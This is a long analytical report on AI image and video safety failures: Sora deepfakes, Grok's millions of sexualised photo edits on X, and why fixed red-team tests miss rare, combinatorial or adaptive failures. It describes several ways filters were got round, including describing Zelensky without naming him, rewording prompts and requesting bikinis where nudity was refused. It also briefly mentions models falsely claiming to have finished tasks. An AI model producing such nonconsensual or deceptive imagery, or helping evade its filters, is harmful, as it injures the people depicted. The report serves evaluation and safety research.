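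That protection was weak in practice. The analysts removed the visible watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool, which left some blurring. Three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters drew millions of views with the watermark still on, and many viewers seem to have believed them. In a later NewsGuard test, reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to identify 92.5% of Sora videos as AI-generated. OpenAI's internal search tools may do much better, but ordinary viewers can't use them.

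NewsGuard also found a case where Sora's filter failed to enforce a clear rule. Sora refused prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, but on 10 October a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a man who looked like him, in military-style clothes outside a large villa. The same prompt no longer worked on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI had probably fixed the problem by then. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk didn't work either.

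### What became of Sora

Videos of dead people kept spreading after OpenAI blocked those of King. In December, The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025) described videos of Queen Elizabeth II praising cheese puffs and Saddam Hussein entering a wrestling ring with a gun.

Under rules OpenAI published on 23 March 2026 in *Creating with Sora safely*, users could now turn photos of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people in them had consented. The company repeated its promise to block public figures but again didn't mention dead people, who can't consent.

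OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in it, but the closure ended that deal before any money changed hands. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work, so safety doesn't appear to have been the reason.

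OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The closure couldn't remove clips that users had already posted elsewhere. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) covers the shutdown. Afterwards, civil society groups complained that people harmed by the videos still had no means of redress.

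## How did photo editing on X produce millions of sexualised images?

In December 2025, X let any user ask its chatbot Grok to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, and Grok posted the result publicly. OpenAI's rules for Sora, by contrast, required a living person's consent before the app would show them. By 8 January, Grok had posted millions of sexualised images, most of them of women. Users had misused Grok in almost the same way seven months earlier.

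### From the edit button to the block

Grok has its own account on X, which replies publicly when users mention it in a post. In late December, X added an "edit image" button that let users alter pictures on the platform, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found that the trend may have begun with adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising, according to Gold in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who didn't appear to have agreed.

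On 31 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owned X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Interest in the feature surged that day, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). In ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis.

The first apparent admission came from Grok itself, which posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The model generated this text, although it reads like a company statement. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) makes the same point about a similar message, in which Grok apologised, at a user's request, for a picture of two young girls. Neither message is evidence of what xAI knew. Better evidence comes from an xAI employee,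 who told a worried user on 1 January that the team was looking into tighter guardrails.

X's safety account warned on 3 January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that X announced no changes to Grok. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it said that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) also quotes a rule against generating such images on X in countries where they are illegal. Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual content.

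### What X added to an image editor

X removed most of the work of misusing a photo editor, because a user could alter a photo already posted there and publish the result with a reply of a few words. In August 2025, xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, was a standalone app with some obstacles to using real photos, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). To abuse a stranger's photo with such an app, someone has to find the photo, save it, upload it, get past any limits and then post the result.

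Most people who mentioned Grok did so in replies under someone else's post. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Of these posts, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were under an original post written by someone else. Many users only wanted a question answered, but in at least a quarter of all the mentions, users asked for an image.

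Because the requests were public, users could copy them. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes users coaching one another on prompts and suggesting new versions of Grok's pictures. Bouchaud found teenagers, mostly girls, who had posted photos of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. These posts showed strangers both a photo and a way to alter it. Other users replied with degrading or sexual requests about the same photos, and Grok complied.

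Grok also posted its results automatically, so users didn't have to decide whether to share a picture after seeing it, as they would with a private editor. The picture appeared in a conversation that the woman's followers might be reading. OpenAI had at least set stricter thresholds for what appeared in Sora's public feed.

Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The edit button had apparently arrived during those earlier nine days, so it can't easily explain the whole jump. Imitation probably explains the rest. Musk's post is a likely cause because of its timing and his huge audience, but people were also learning from news coverage what Grok would do, and the daily totals don't show how much each contributed.

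### Three counts

Three groups estimated how many of Grok's pictures were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated the total from a random sample of the images Grok had posted. Conger and colleagues examined a much larger batch. AI Forensics reported percentages but didn't estimate a total.

| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
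| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million | None |

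Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, a second classified those images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. They examined images from 1 to 7 January, so the estimate relies on the days on either side being similar.

In CCDH's estimate, each sampled image represents about 231 that Grok posted, a ratio calculated from the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

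Sexualised images: 12,995 × 231 = about 3 million.

Sexualised images that appeared to show children: 101 × 231 = about 23,000.

With a random sample of this size, chance could shift the first estimate by only about 1% either way. The second is much less certain because it depends on 101 pictures. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's total is 1.2 million higher than that of the New York Times. Its two extra days explain little of the gap, because applying CCDH's 65% to the smaller total of 4.4 million images would still give almost 2.9 million. The different definitions explain more. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. The New York Times counted only women and calls its estimate conservative.

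The AI Forensics figures suggest that the restriction to women explains part of the gap between the New York Times and CCDH estimates. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way, close to the 41% in the New York Times analysis. If 81% of CCDH's sexualised images also showed women, those images would make up 53% of its sample. That is still well above 41%, so CCDH's wider definition, or a more lenient model, probably explains the rest of the gap.

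All three groups relied on AI to label the pictures, which can wrongly flag some and miss others. A model may detect a bikini but can't distinguish an insult from a swimwear advert or an adult performer's own promotion. It may also fail to flag a picture of a fully dressed woman with something white on her face. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* describes users asking Grok to "splatter glue" on a woman, a request whose sexual meaning people recognise more readily than software does.

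Age is the hardest thing to label. CCDH's 101 images are about one in 200 of its sample, so a model that misclassified one adult in 200 as a child would wrongly flag about as many pictures. A category this small therefore needs human checks. Bouchaud examined by hand the 2% of images in which Google's Gemini had classified someone as 18 or younger, and identified 30 that showed young women or girls, some of them very young, in minimal attire. Checking only these images removes false alarms but misses any child whom Gemini classified as an adult.

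Bouchaud also checked 100 images to confirm the clothing figures. The check rules out a large error, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

None of these counts shows how many images were made without consent, which is what most of the women were complaining about. The Guardian reported the closest figure, from a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing added or removed. These were requests rather than finished images, so multiplying that share by the other totals wouldn't give a valid count.

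The totals also leave out anything that users made privately. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) notes that X publicly displayed the kind of images that people may be making and sharing privately with other tools. X's rivals may therefore look better partly because nobody can count their users' images. Even so, the scale on X was exceptional. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

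By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced its block only on 14 January, so much of the drop probably came from restricting access to paying users or from unannounced changes. The number of these images fell more sharply than the percentage, because Grok was also posting far fewer images by then.

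### What a prompt-by-prompt test would miss

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but agreed to requests for revealing clothes. It would therefore have done fairly well on a test that checked only for nudity. If a tester had uploaded a photo of a clothed woman and typed "put her in a bikini", Grok would have returned a realistic picture of her in one, and the grader would have passed it.

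A stricter grader could fail every image of someone in a bikini, but that would include images made for a woman who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her, or for a shop that wants a catalogue picture. Neither grader can separate these uses from abuse, because the prompt and the picture may be identical. The harm depends on consent and audience, as it does with the Sora videos of King.

Such a test also misses volume, because it measures how often a system fails per request, and that rate can stay the same while the number of requests rises sharply. If 41% of Grok's images had already been sexualised pictures of women in the nine days before Musk's post, that would have been about 128,000 images, compared with 1.8 million in the next nine days. A prompt-by-prompt test would have given Grok the same score in both periods.

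The harm to one person can also build up. If 20 strangers alter a woman's photo under her post, a grader who rates each picture separately may find each one fairly mild and miss the harm of being targeted by 20 people.

Testers could recreate some of this setting by posting a photo from one account, asking for the edit from another, and recording a failure if Grok published a sexualised result. X already knows whether the person making a request also posted the photo. An image classifier wouldn't have this information, though it is only a rough clue to consent because people often post pictures of their friends.

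Sexualised images of children are abusive no matter who requests or sees them, so an ordinary test could have checked whether Grok refused to put a child from an uploaded photo into revealing clothes. A year earlier, OpenAI had tested a classifier designed to spot real children in pictures for the first Sora. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can "absolutely" build such a check. He listed the drawbacks as slower responses, more computing and some refusals of harmless requests.

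### A misuse that had already happened

In May 2025, X users replied to women's photos with "remove her clothes", and Grok posted pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. Maiberg (2025) first reported this in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, and Newcombe adds in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok already refused requests for full nudity. The method, the public replies and the choice of clothing were the same in December.

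After Maiberg's report, Grok began to answer such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, so xAI had probably noticed the problem and changed something. But in June, a post about Grok altering photos of real women drew more than 27 million views, so the fix either covered too few phrasings or didn't last.

The next warnings concerned Grok Imagine, which xAI released in August with a "spicy" setting for videos. A journalist at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity, as Hawkinson (2025) describes in *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, responded with a statement titled *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

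In the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), fifteen groups reported that Grok didn't offer its "spicy" setting for real photos that users uploaded. They warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment with a small change, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

A tester could easily have turned that sentence into a test. But xAI may not have read the letter, which the groups sent to state and federal authorities, and it was about a video setting rather than edits in replies. The May reports are better evidence that xAI had been warned, because they described the exact misuse and Grok's behaviour changed after they appeared.

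Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for the Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told them that X's safety teams had also warned management repeatedly that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked with Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

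Some of these people spoke anonymously and some may have had grievances, and the 90% figure is only one person's impression. But their accounts fit the public record, and other reporters heard similar things. One of Gold's sources said staff at X had raised concerns directly with Musk. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* summarises interviews in which twelve xAI workers said they had encountered large amounts of explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse imagery.

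### What xAI published and said

xAI seems to have published no test results for the photo-editing feature. The nearest document is xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which came out in November, the month before the button. It covers a language model. On several thousand forbidden text requests, the two versions of Grok 4.1 gave an answer 7% and 5% of the time. xAI also describes a filter that was supposed to reject requests for child sexual abuse material, but it gives error rates only for requests about biology and chemistry. None of the tests asked Grok to make or edit a picture.

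In the card, xAI also admits that its refusal test included prompts in six languages, but a settings mistake had limited the results in earlier cards to the English ones. xAI published the first of those cards late. It had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI doesn't seem to have changed its refusal test much after the scandal. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated April, reuses it. Each item is a single request, so the test doesn't cover replies, audiences or repeated edits of the same person.

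European law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create, and X has filed three annual reports on these risks. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of them mentions Grok as a risk. One classes the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely connected to it. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks before it deployed Grok's functions.

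xAI itself explained very little. It answered several journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", although X didn't deny that the images existed, as Fortune (2026) points out. When X announced its block, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

Musk gave the fullest defence, saying that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produced something unexpected, which the company then fixed. Hacking doesn't explain most of what happened, because "Put her in a bikini" is a plain request, and Grok had been granting similar ones since May. His remark about naked images also doesn't cover pictures of children in bikinis or transparent clothes.

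### Who knew, and who decided

By the standard used for the other cases, this failure was known before launch, and it is the clearest example of one that a company accepted. Gold's source said that at a meeting within weeks of the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. He had commercial reasons to prefer fewer restrictions, since he was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December.

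X cut the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire from about half to under a tenth in roughly two weeks, so it could have made much of that reduction before launch.

It is less clear whether anybody expected millions of images, or whether the people who launched the button had weighed the warnings. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members, and three senior employees with safety duties announced their departures in early December. X had its own safety staff, but they had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. They usually found child abuse images by matching uploads against a database of known ones, which doesn't work for a picture that Grok has just made. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had struggled even to find out which xAI team to contact.

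## Would a larger test have caught these failures?

A larger test would not have caught most of these failures. Grok's pictures of women in bikinis and Gemini's racially mixed German soldiers were so easy to produce that a few requests of the right kind would have shown the problem. Extra prompts are more useful for failures that are rare, appear only in particular combinations, or come and go when a user repeats the same request.

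### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose no unsafe image had got past the safeguards when OpenAI ran its 3,112 adversarial prompts for Images 2.0. (In reality, 27 did.) The safeguards might still have a small failure rate that the test missed by chance.

Let p be the chance of failure on each try and n the number of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p can be before a clean result becomes less than 5% likely:

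(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For 3,112 tries, it gives 3 ÷ 3,112, or just under 0.1%, so a test with no failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from zero to about one in a thousand. At that upper limit, the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days would include about 4,200 failures. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies a rate from a test of OpenAI's product to the number of images posted by xAI's.

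To show that failures occur less than once in a million images, a company would need to test 3 million images and find no failures. Users of OpenAI's image tools make that many in about eight minutes, at the rate of 4 billion images a week that Mediasat gives. In general, a test of n images with no failures is still consistent with up to 3N ÷ n failures among N images in use. To bring that limit below one, the test would have to be more than three times as large as the deployment.

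The rule also makes generous assumptions about the prompts and the grader. If the 3,112 prompts were really ten rewordings each of about 311 ideas, they might provide little more evidence than 311 independent tries, which would raise the limit to about 1%. A grader that recognises only half of all failures doubles the limit, and one that never recognises a certain kind of failure sets no limit on it at all, however many images it grades. The prompts also have to resemble those in use, so finding no failures on requests for gore sets no limit on the failure rate for menus.

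By the same formula, a common failure takes only a few tests to find. A person who worked with Grok's image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. At that rate, two requests would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one such picture. Even a failure that occurs half the time would have about a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five tries.

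### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test that records only a pass or a fail for each prompt doesn't measure how likely the prompt is to cause a failure. If a system refuses a request 99 times in 100 and complies once, a tester who makes the request once will probably record a pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a particular query draws out a particular behaviour. In this example, the elicitation probability of compliance is 1%.

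Even if no single query looks dangerous in a test, a large number of them can be likely to produce at least one harmful answer. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 95%.

Often, though, a few unusually effective queries account for much of the risk. A test of 1,000 queries probably won't include the worst query in 100,000, so testers have to estimate its elicitation probability from the queries the test does include. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. An invented example shows the pattern, with each probability written as a power of ten.

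| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 10^−3 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 10^−2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 10^−1.33 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | 10^−0.89 |

The exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, a pattern that forms a straight line on suitable axes. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use. They base the shape of this pattern on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. The theory allows three shapes, and they assume the one called Gumbel.

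To test the method, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with what happened on up to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, the behaviour they forecast was writing one specific harmful sentence, because calculating the probability that a language model will write a given sentence takes little compute.

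The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries rather than the most extreme ones. A low forecast gives a developer false confidence. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly.

In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether any contained a keyword that would make the answer useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

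The method works on text, but nobody seems to have shown that it works for image generators. An evaluator can't easily calculate the probability that a model will draw, say, a recognisable politician in handcuffs, because countless different pictures would qualify. The evaluator could instead estimate it by generating many pictures from each prompt, but 100 pictures for each of 1,000 prompts would mean grading 100,000 pictures. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 100 would also make every prompt appear to have an elicitation probability of about 1%, which would hide the small probabilities that the forecast depends on.

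Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. They suggest using past traffic or a small trial to get realistic queries, but point out that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. Testers must also define the behaviour they are looking for. The method could have estimated how often Sora's filters would let through a forbidden video, but it could not have predicted that families would object to videos the rules allowed.

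### Too many combinations to try

Some failures are common only under a particular combination of conditions. Suppose a company wants to test nine policy categories, the number in OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, across 20 languages, three input types (text, a photo or a sketch) and five editing depths, from the first picture to a fourth round of changes. Apart from the nine categories, these numbers are invented.

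9 × 20 × 3 × 5 = 2,700 combinations

A set of 3,112 prompts would provide about one prompt for each of the 2,700 combinations. A combination that fails half the time would have an even chance of passing a single test. To be reasonably confident that no combination fails more than 1% of the time, the company would need about 300 tests of each without a failure, or 810,000 in total. It would need twice as many if it also wanted to compare a private chat with a public reply.

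Testers need far fewer prompts to cover every pair of settings than to cover every full combination. Here, 180 prompts are enough. Each language appears once with each policy category, and the testers rotate the input types and editing depths so that every other pair also appears at least once. This test would probably catch a generator that reliably draws forged prescriptions when someone asks in Portuguese, because that fault depends on only two settings. But the 180 prompts include just one in 15 of the full combinations, so they would usually miss a fault that needs a specific combination of language, category, input type and editing depth.

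A company can list its system's languages and input types much more easily than the things people might put in a picture. A thousand everyday objects and people form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

### Harmless things that become harmful together

In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested pictures that combine harmless things into something harmful. A syringe or white powder alone is harmless, but a picture of both suggests drug use.

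To find such pairs, the researchers asked a language model to suggest combinations while playing people of various ages, faiths, occupations and ethnicities. Experts kept 51 pairs. Fourteen involved hate or discrimination, 12 involved violence, and the rest covered topics such as restricted goods, public crises and sexual content. Another language model wrote about 100,000 prompts, which software and three human reviewers cut to roughly 20,000. Of these, 5,851 are requests for a pair in one picture, and most of the others are requests for one item alone.

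Zhang and colleagues tested 13 image generators, including OpenAI's GPT-image-2, and trained a classifier to judge the pictures. They distinguished pictures that were safe because the model avoided the harmful meaning from those that were safe only because it failed to draw both things. The last column of the table counts only pictures in which both appeared.

| Model | Drew both things | Avoided an unsafe combination | Avoided it when both things appeared |
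|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest of these models, looks safest in the third column mainly because it often left something out of its images. A better generator can therefore score worse on safety even if its safeguards haven't changed. When a company reuses an old test, the previous model's reassuring score may partly reflect what that model couldn't draw.

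GPT-image-2 did somewhat better when the researchers supplied images. It avoided the unsafe meaning in 22.8% of successful results when asked to merge two harmless images, and in 26.9% when asked to add one thing to an existing image. These figures, like those for GPT-image-2 in the table, come from sets of 510 requests.

The rates don't measure how often ordinary users get harmful pictures. The researchers excluded tricks such as disguised words, but they told the language model to make each pair express a particular harm. They also discarded prompts for which FLUX.1 hadn't drawn the right things, which partly explains its nearly perfect score for drawing both things in a pair. Some pairs are also debatable, such as a child and an arcade, which the researchers associate with underage gambling but most parents would see as a child playing games.

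Their experiment with filters is more relevant to the value of larger tests. The standard Stable Diffusion safety filter caught none of the harmful combinations, and a filter trained to find nudity and similar content caught 0.6%. The researchers then trained two other filters on examples of these combinations. They tested each filter first on new pictures of the combinations in its training data, and then on combinations that were not in that data.

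| Filter | Recall before training | Recall on familiar pairs | Recall on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

More examples clearly helped, even with new pairs. But a company that tested MultiHeaded only on familiar pairs would think it missed about one harmful picture in ten, when it missed nearly one in three from new pairs. Adding thousands more pictures of the same pairs would make the 90.6% estimate more precise without revealing the problem. A better test would use whole pairs withheld from the engineers who train the filter.

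Even a complete list of pairs would go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new meme or social context can make a previously harmless combination offensive.

### Right on one try, wrong on the next

A score of 97% on a test can mean that a model always fails 3% of the questions, or that it has a 3% chance of failing each question. A tester who asks each question once can't tell which. If each question were asked five times, the first model would answer 97% of the questions correctly every time, and the second only about 86% (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

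Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark that measures this kind of consistency. It uses 544 elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic abilities to test whether a model can solve each task and slight variations of it every time.

The exam tests models that answer questions about text and pictures, not models that generate images. In one example, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Companies that use similar models to grade or filter images need the same consistency, because a grader that usually detects an extra finger or a face in the background may miss it in a slightly different picture.

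Consistency also matters to anyone who needs many pictures. If a generator drew each dish correctly 97% of the time, a 40-dish menu would have only about a 30% chance of containing no mistakes. The restaurant owner would reasonably consider the tool unreliable, even though its developer could truthfully report 97% accuracy.

A user who is refused forbidden content can ask again. If a prompt gets an unsafe picture through 2% of the time, a user who tries it 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that tries each prompt only once would usually record a pass for this one.

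The remedy is to repeat the same prompts and report the results for each prompt. OpenAI did repeat its prompts when it tested the thinking mode of Images 2.0, but it pooled the results, so readers can't tell whether the 58 unsafe images that got through came from many prompts that fail occasionally or from a few that fail nearly every time. Engineers could block a few bad prompts fairly easily, but occasional failures spread across hundreds of prompts would be much harder to fix.

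### The same questions every time

A fixed set of prompts can't show what a determined person could do, because that person changes the request after each refusal. Images 2.5 did about as well as Images 2.0 on OpenAI's fixed set. But an outside study found some newer image models easier to misuse than their predecessors, as EURweb and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reported in October 2026.

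Such results can both be correct. Suppose one phrasing in 100 defeats a product's safeguards. A fixed test with many phrasings will show a failure rate of about 1%. Someone who keeps trying new phrasings will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that works, but can then reuse it and almost always succeed. Other people can copy it, as users did on X. The 1% is the share of tested phrasings that work, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards will fail once someone has found one.

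Adaptive tests also have a drawback, because their results depend on the effort and skill of whoever runs them. If a team spends a day testing last year's model and a month testing this year's, the newer model will probably look worse. A fair comparison needs the same effort on both, and even then a method may happen to suit one model better.

Even a small, non-adaptive test can give different results from a fixed set. In October 2026, NewsGuard asked Images 2.5 for incriminating pictures of 20 candidates in the US midterm elections, ten from each party. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026), NewsGuard got 16 of them. One showed a Senate candidate at a party with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although there is no evidence that they ever met.

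In OpenAI's own test, 0.35% of political prompts would have led to an unsafe image reaching the user with one version of Images 2.5, and 0.71% with the other. In the category labeled "other", which includes compromising fakes of real people, the rates were 1.64% and 1.53%. Twenty requests is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between these rates and 80%.

OpenAI and NewsGuard probably used different prompts. NewsGuard considered that its requests broke OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI's automated grader may have passed some pictures that NewsGuard would have failed. OpenAI doesn't publish its prompts or its graders' decisions, so outsiders can't check. Infobae also describes a test by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, in which the standard version of ChatGPT answered requests for photos of election fraud with cartoon-style drawings. Infobae suggests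 that NewsGuard's newer generator and its focus on real people might explain the difference. If so, even thousands of prompts about ballot boxes might not show evaluators how a generator responds when someone names a candidate.

Fixed tests also go out of date as products change. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and had replaced it with Images 2.6 by early November. Mediasat reports that the new version can make animated GIFs by drawing a series of frames that play in a loop. Testing more prompts for still pictures would not reveal a harm that depends on movement, such as a gesture that becomes obscene only when the frames play in order, and neither would checking each frame separately.

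### Which failures more prompts could have caught

More prompts of the same kind would have helped most where a company already had a rule and a roughly suitable way to score violations. Sora refused requests that named Volodymyr Zelensky but generated a man who looked like him when NewsGuard described him without using his name. Testing more descriptions would probably have caught this before launch. OpenAI might also have caught the false pictures of midterm candidates by adding more named politicians to its political category, assuming its grader judged the results as NewsGuard did.

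Larger samples of ordinary requests could also expose over-realization. Huang and colleagues' figures suggest roughly 81 such failures per 10,000 real prompts, so a test of 3,112 prompts would contain about 25, enough for someone to notice a pattern. But several common automatic measures score the wrong picture higher than the correct one, so a larger test that used them would only make engineers more confident in the wrong model.

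Just Eat provides the clearest evidence that test size wasn't the main problem. The company said that a person checked every AI image. If that is true, no larger test of the published images was possible. The checkers needed different instructions, such as to compare each image with what the restaurant sells, and in the soda bread case they needed to know what soda bread is.

Google would have needed different prompts and different scoring to catch Gemini's errors in historical images. A million more requests for "a doctor" would only have confirmed that Gemini drew a range of people, as Google intended.

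More prompts about Martin Luther King wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI's rules allowed the videos.

If xAI had used ten times as many text requests in its refusal test for Grok 4.1, it would have measured the refusal rate for text more precisely but still not tested any photo edits.

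## Which methods find failures that nobody listed in advance?

Evaluators can find some failures they didn't list in advance by taking test cases from sources other than their own imagination, such as real conversations, a diagram of the product, an automated search or the public. The best-measured of these methods is deployment simulation, in which a company replays past conversations using an unreleased model to estimate how the model will behave after release. OpenAI has tested it on text and code but doesn't seem to have published a version for images or video.

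### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
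4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the automated graders, and count how often each kind appears. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Only the audit can find a failure that nobody had listed, but most of the published evidence concerns the forecasts.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

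They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a large change would be a rise or a fall. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

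Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the scores were tied and couldn't show which model was worse. That is a real weakness, but it means much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category that had become too easy. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

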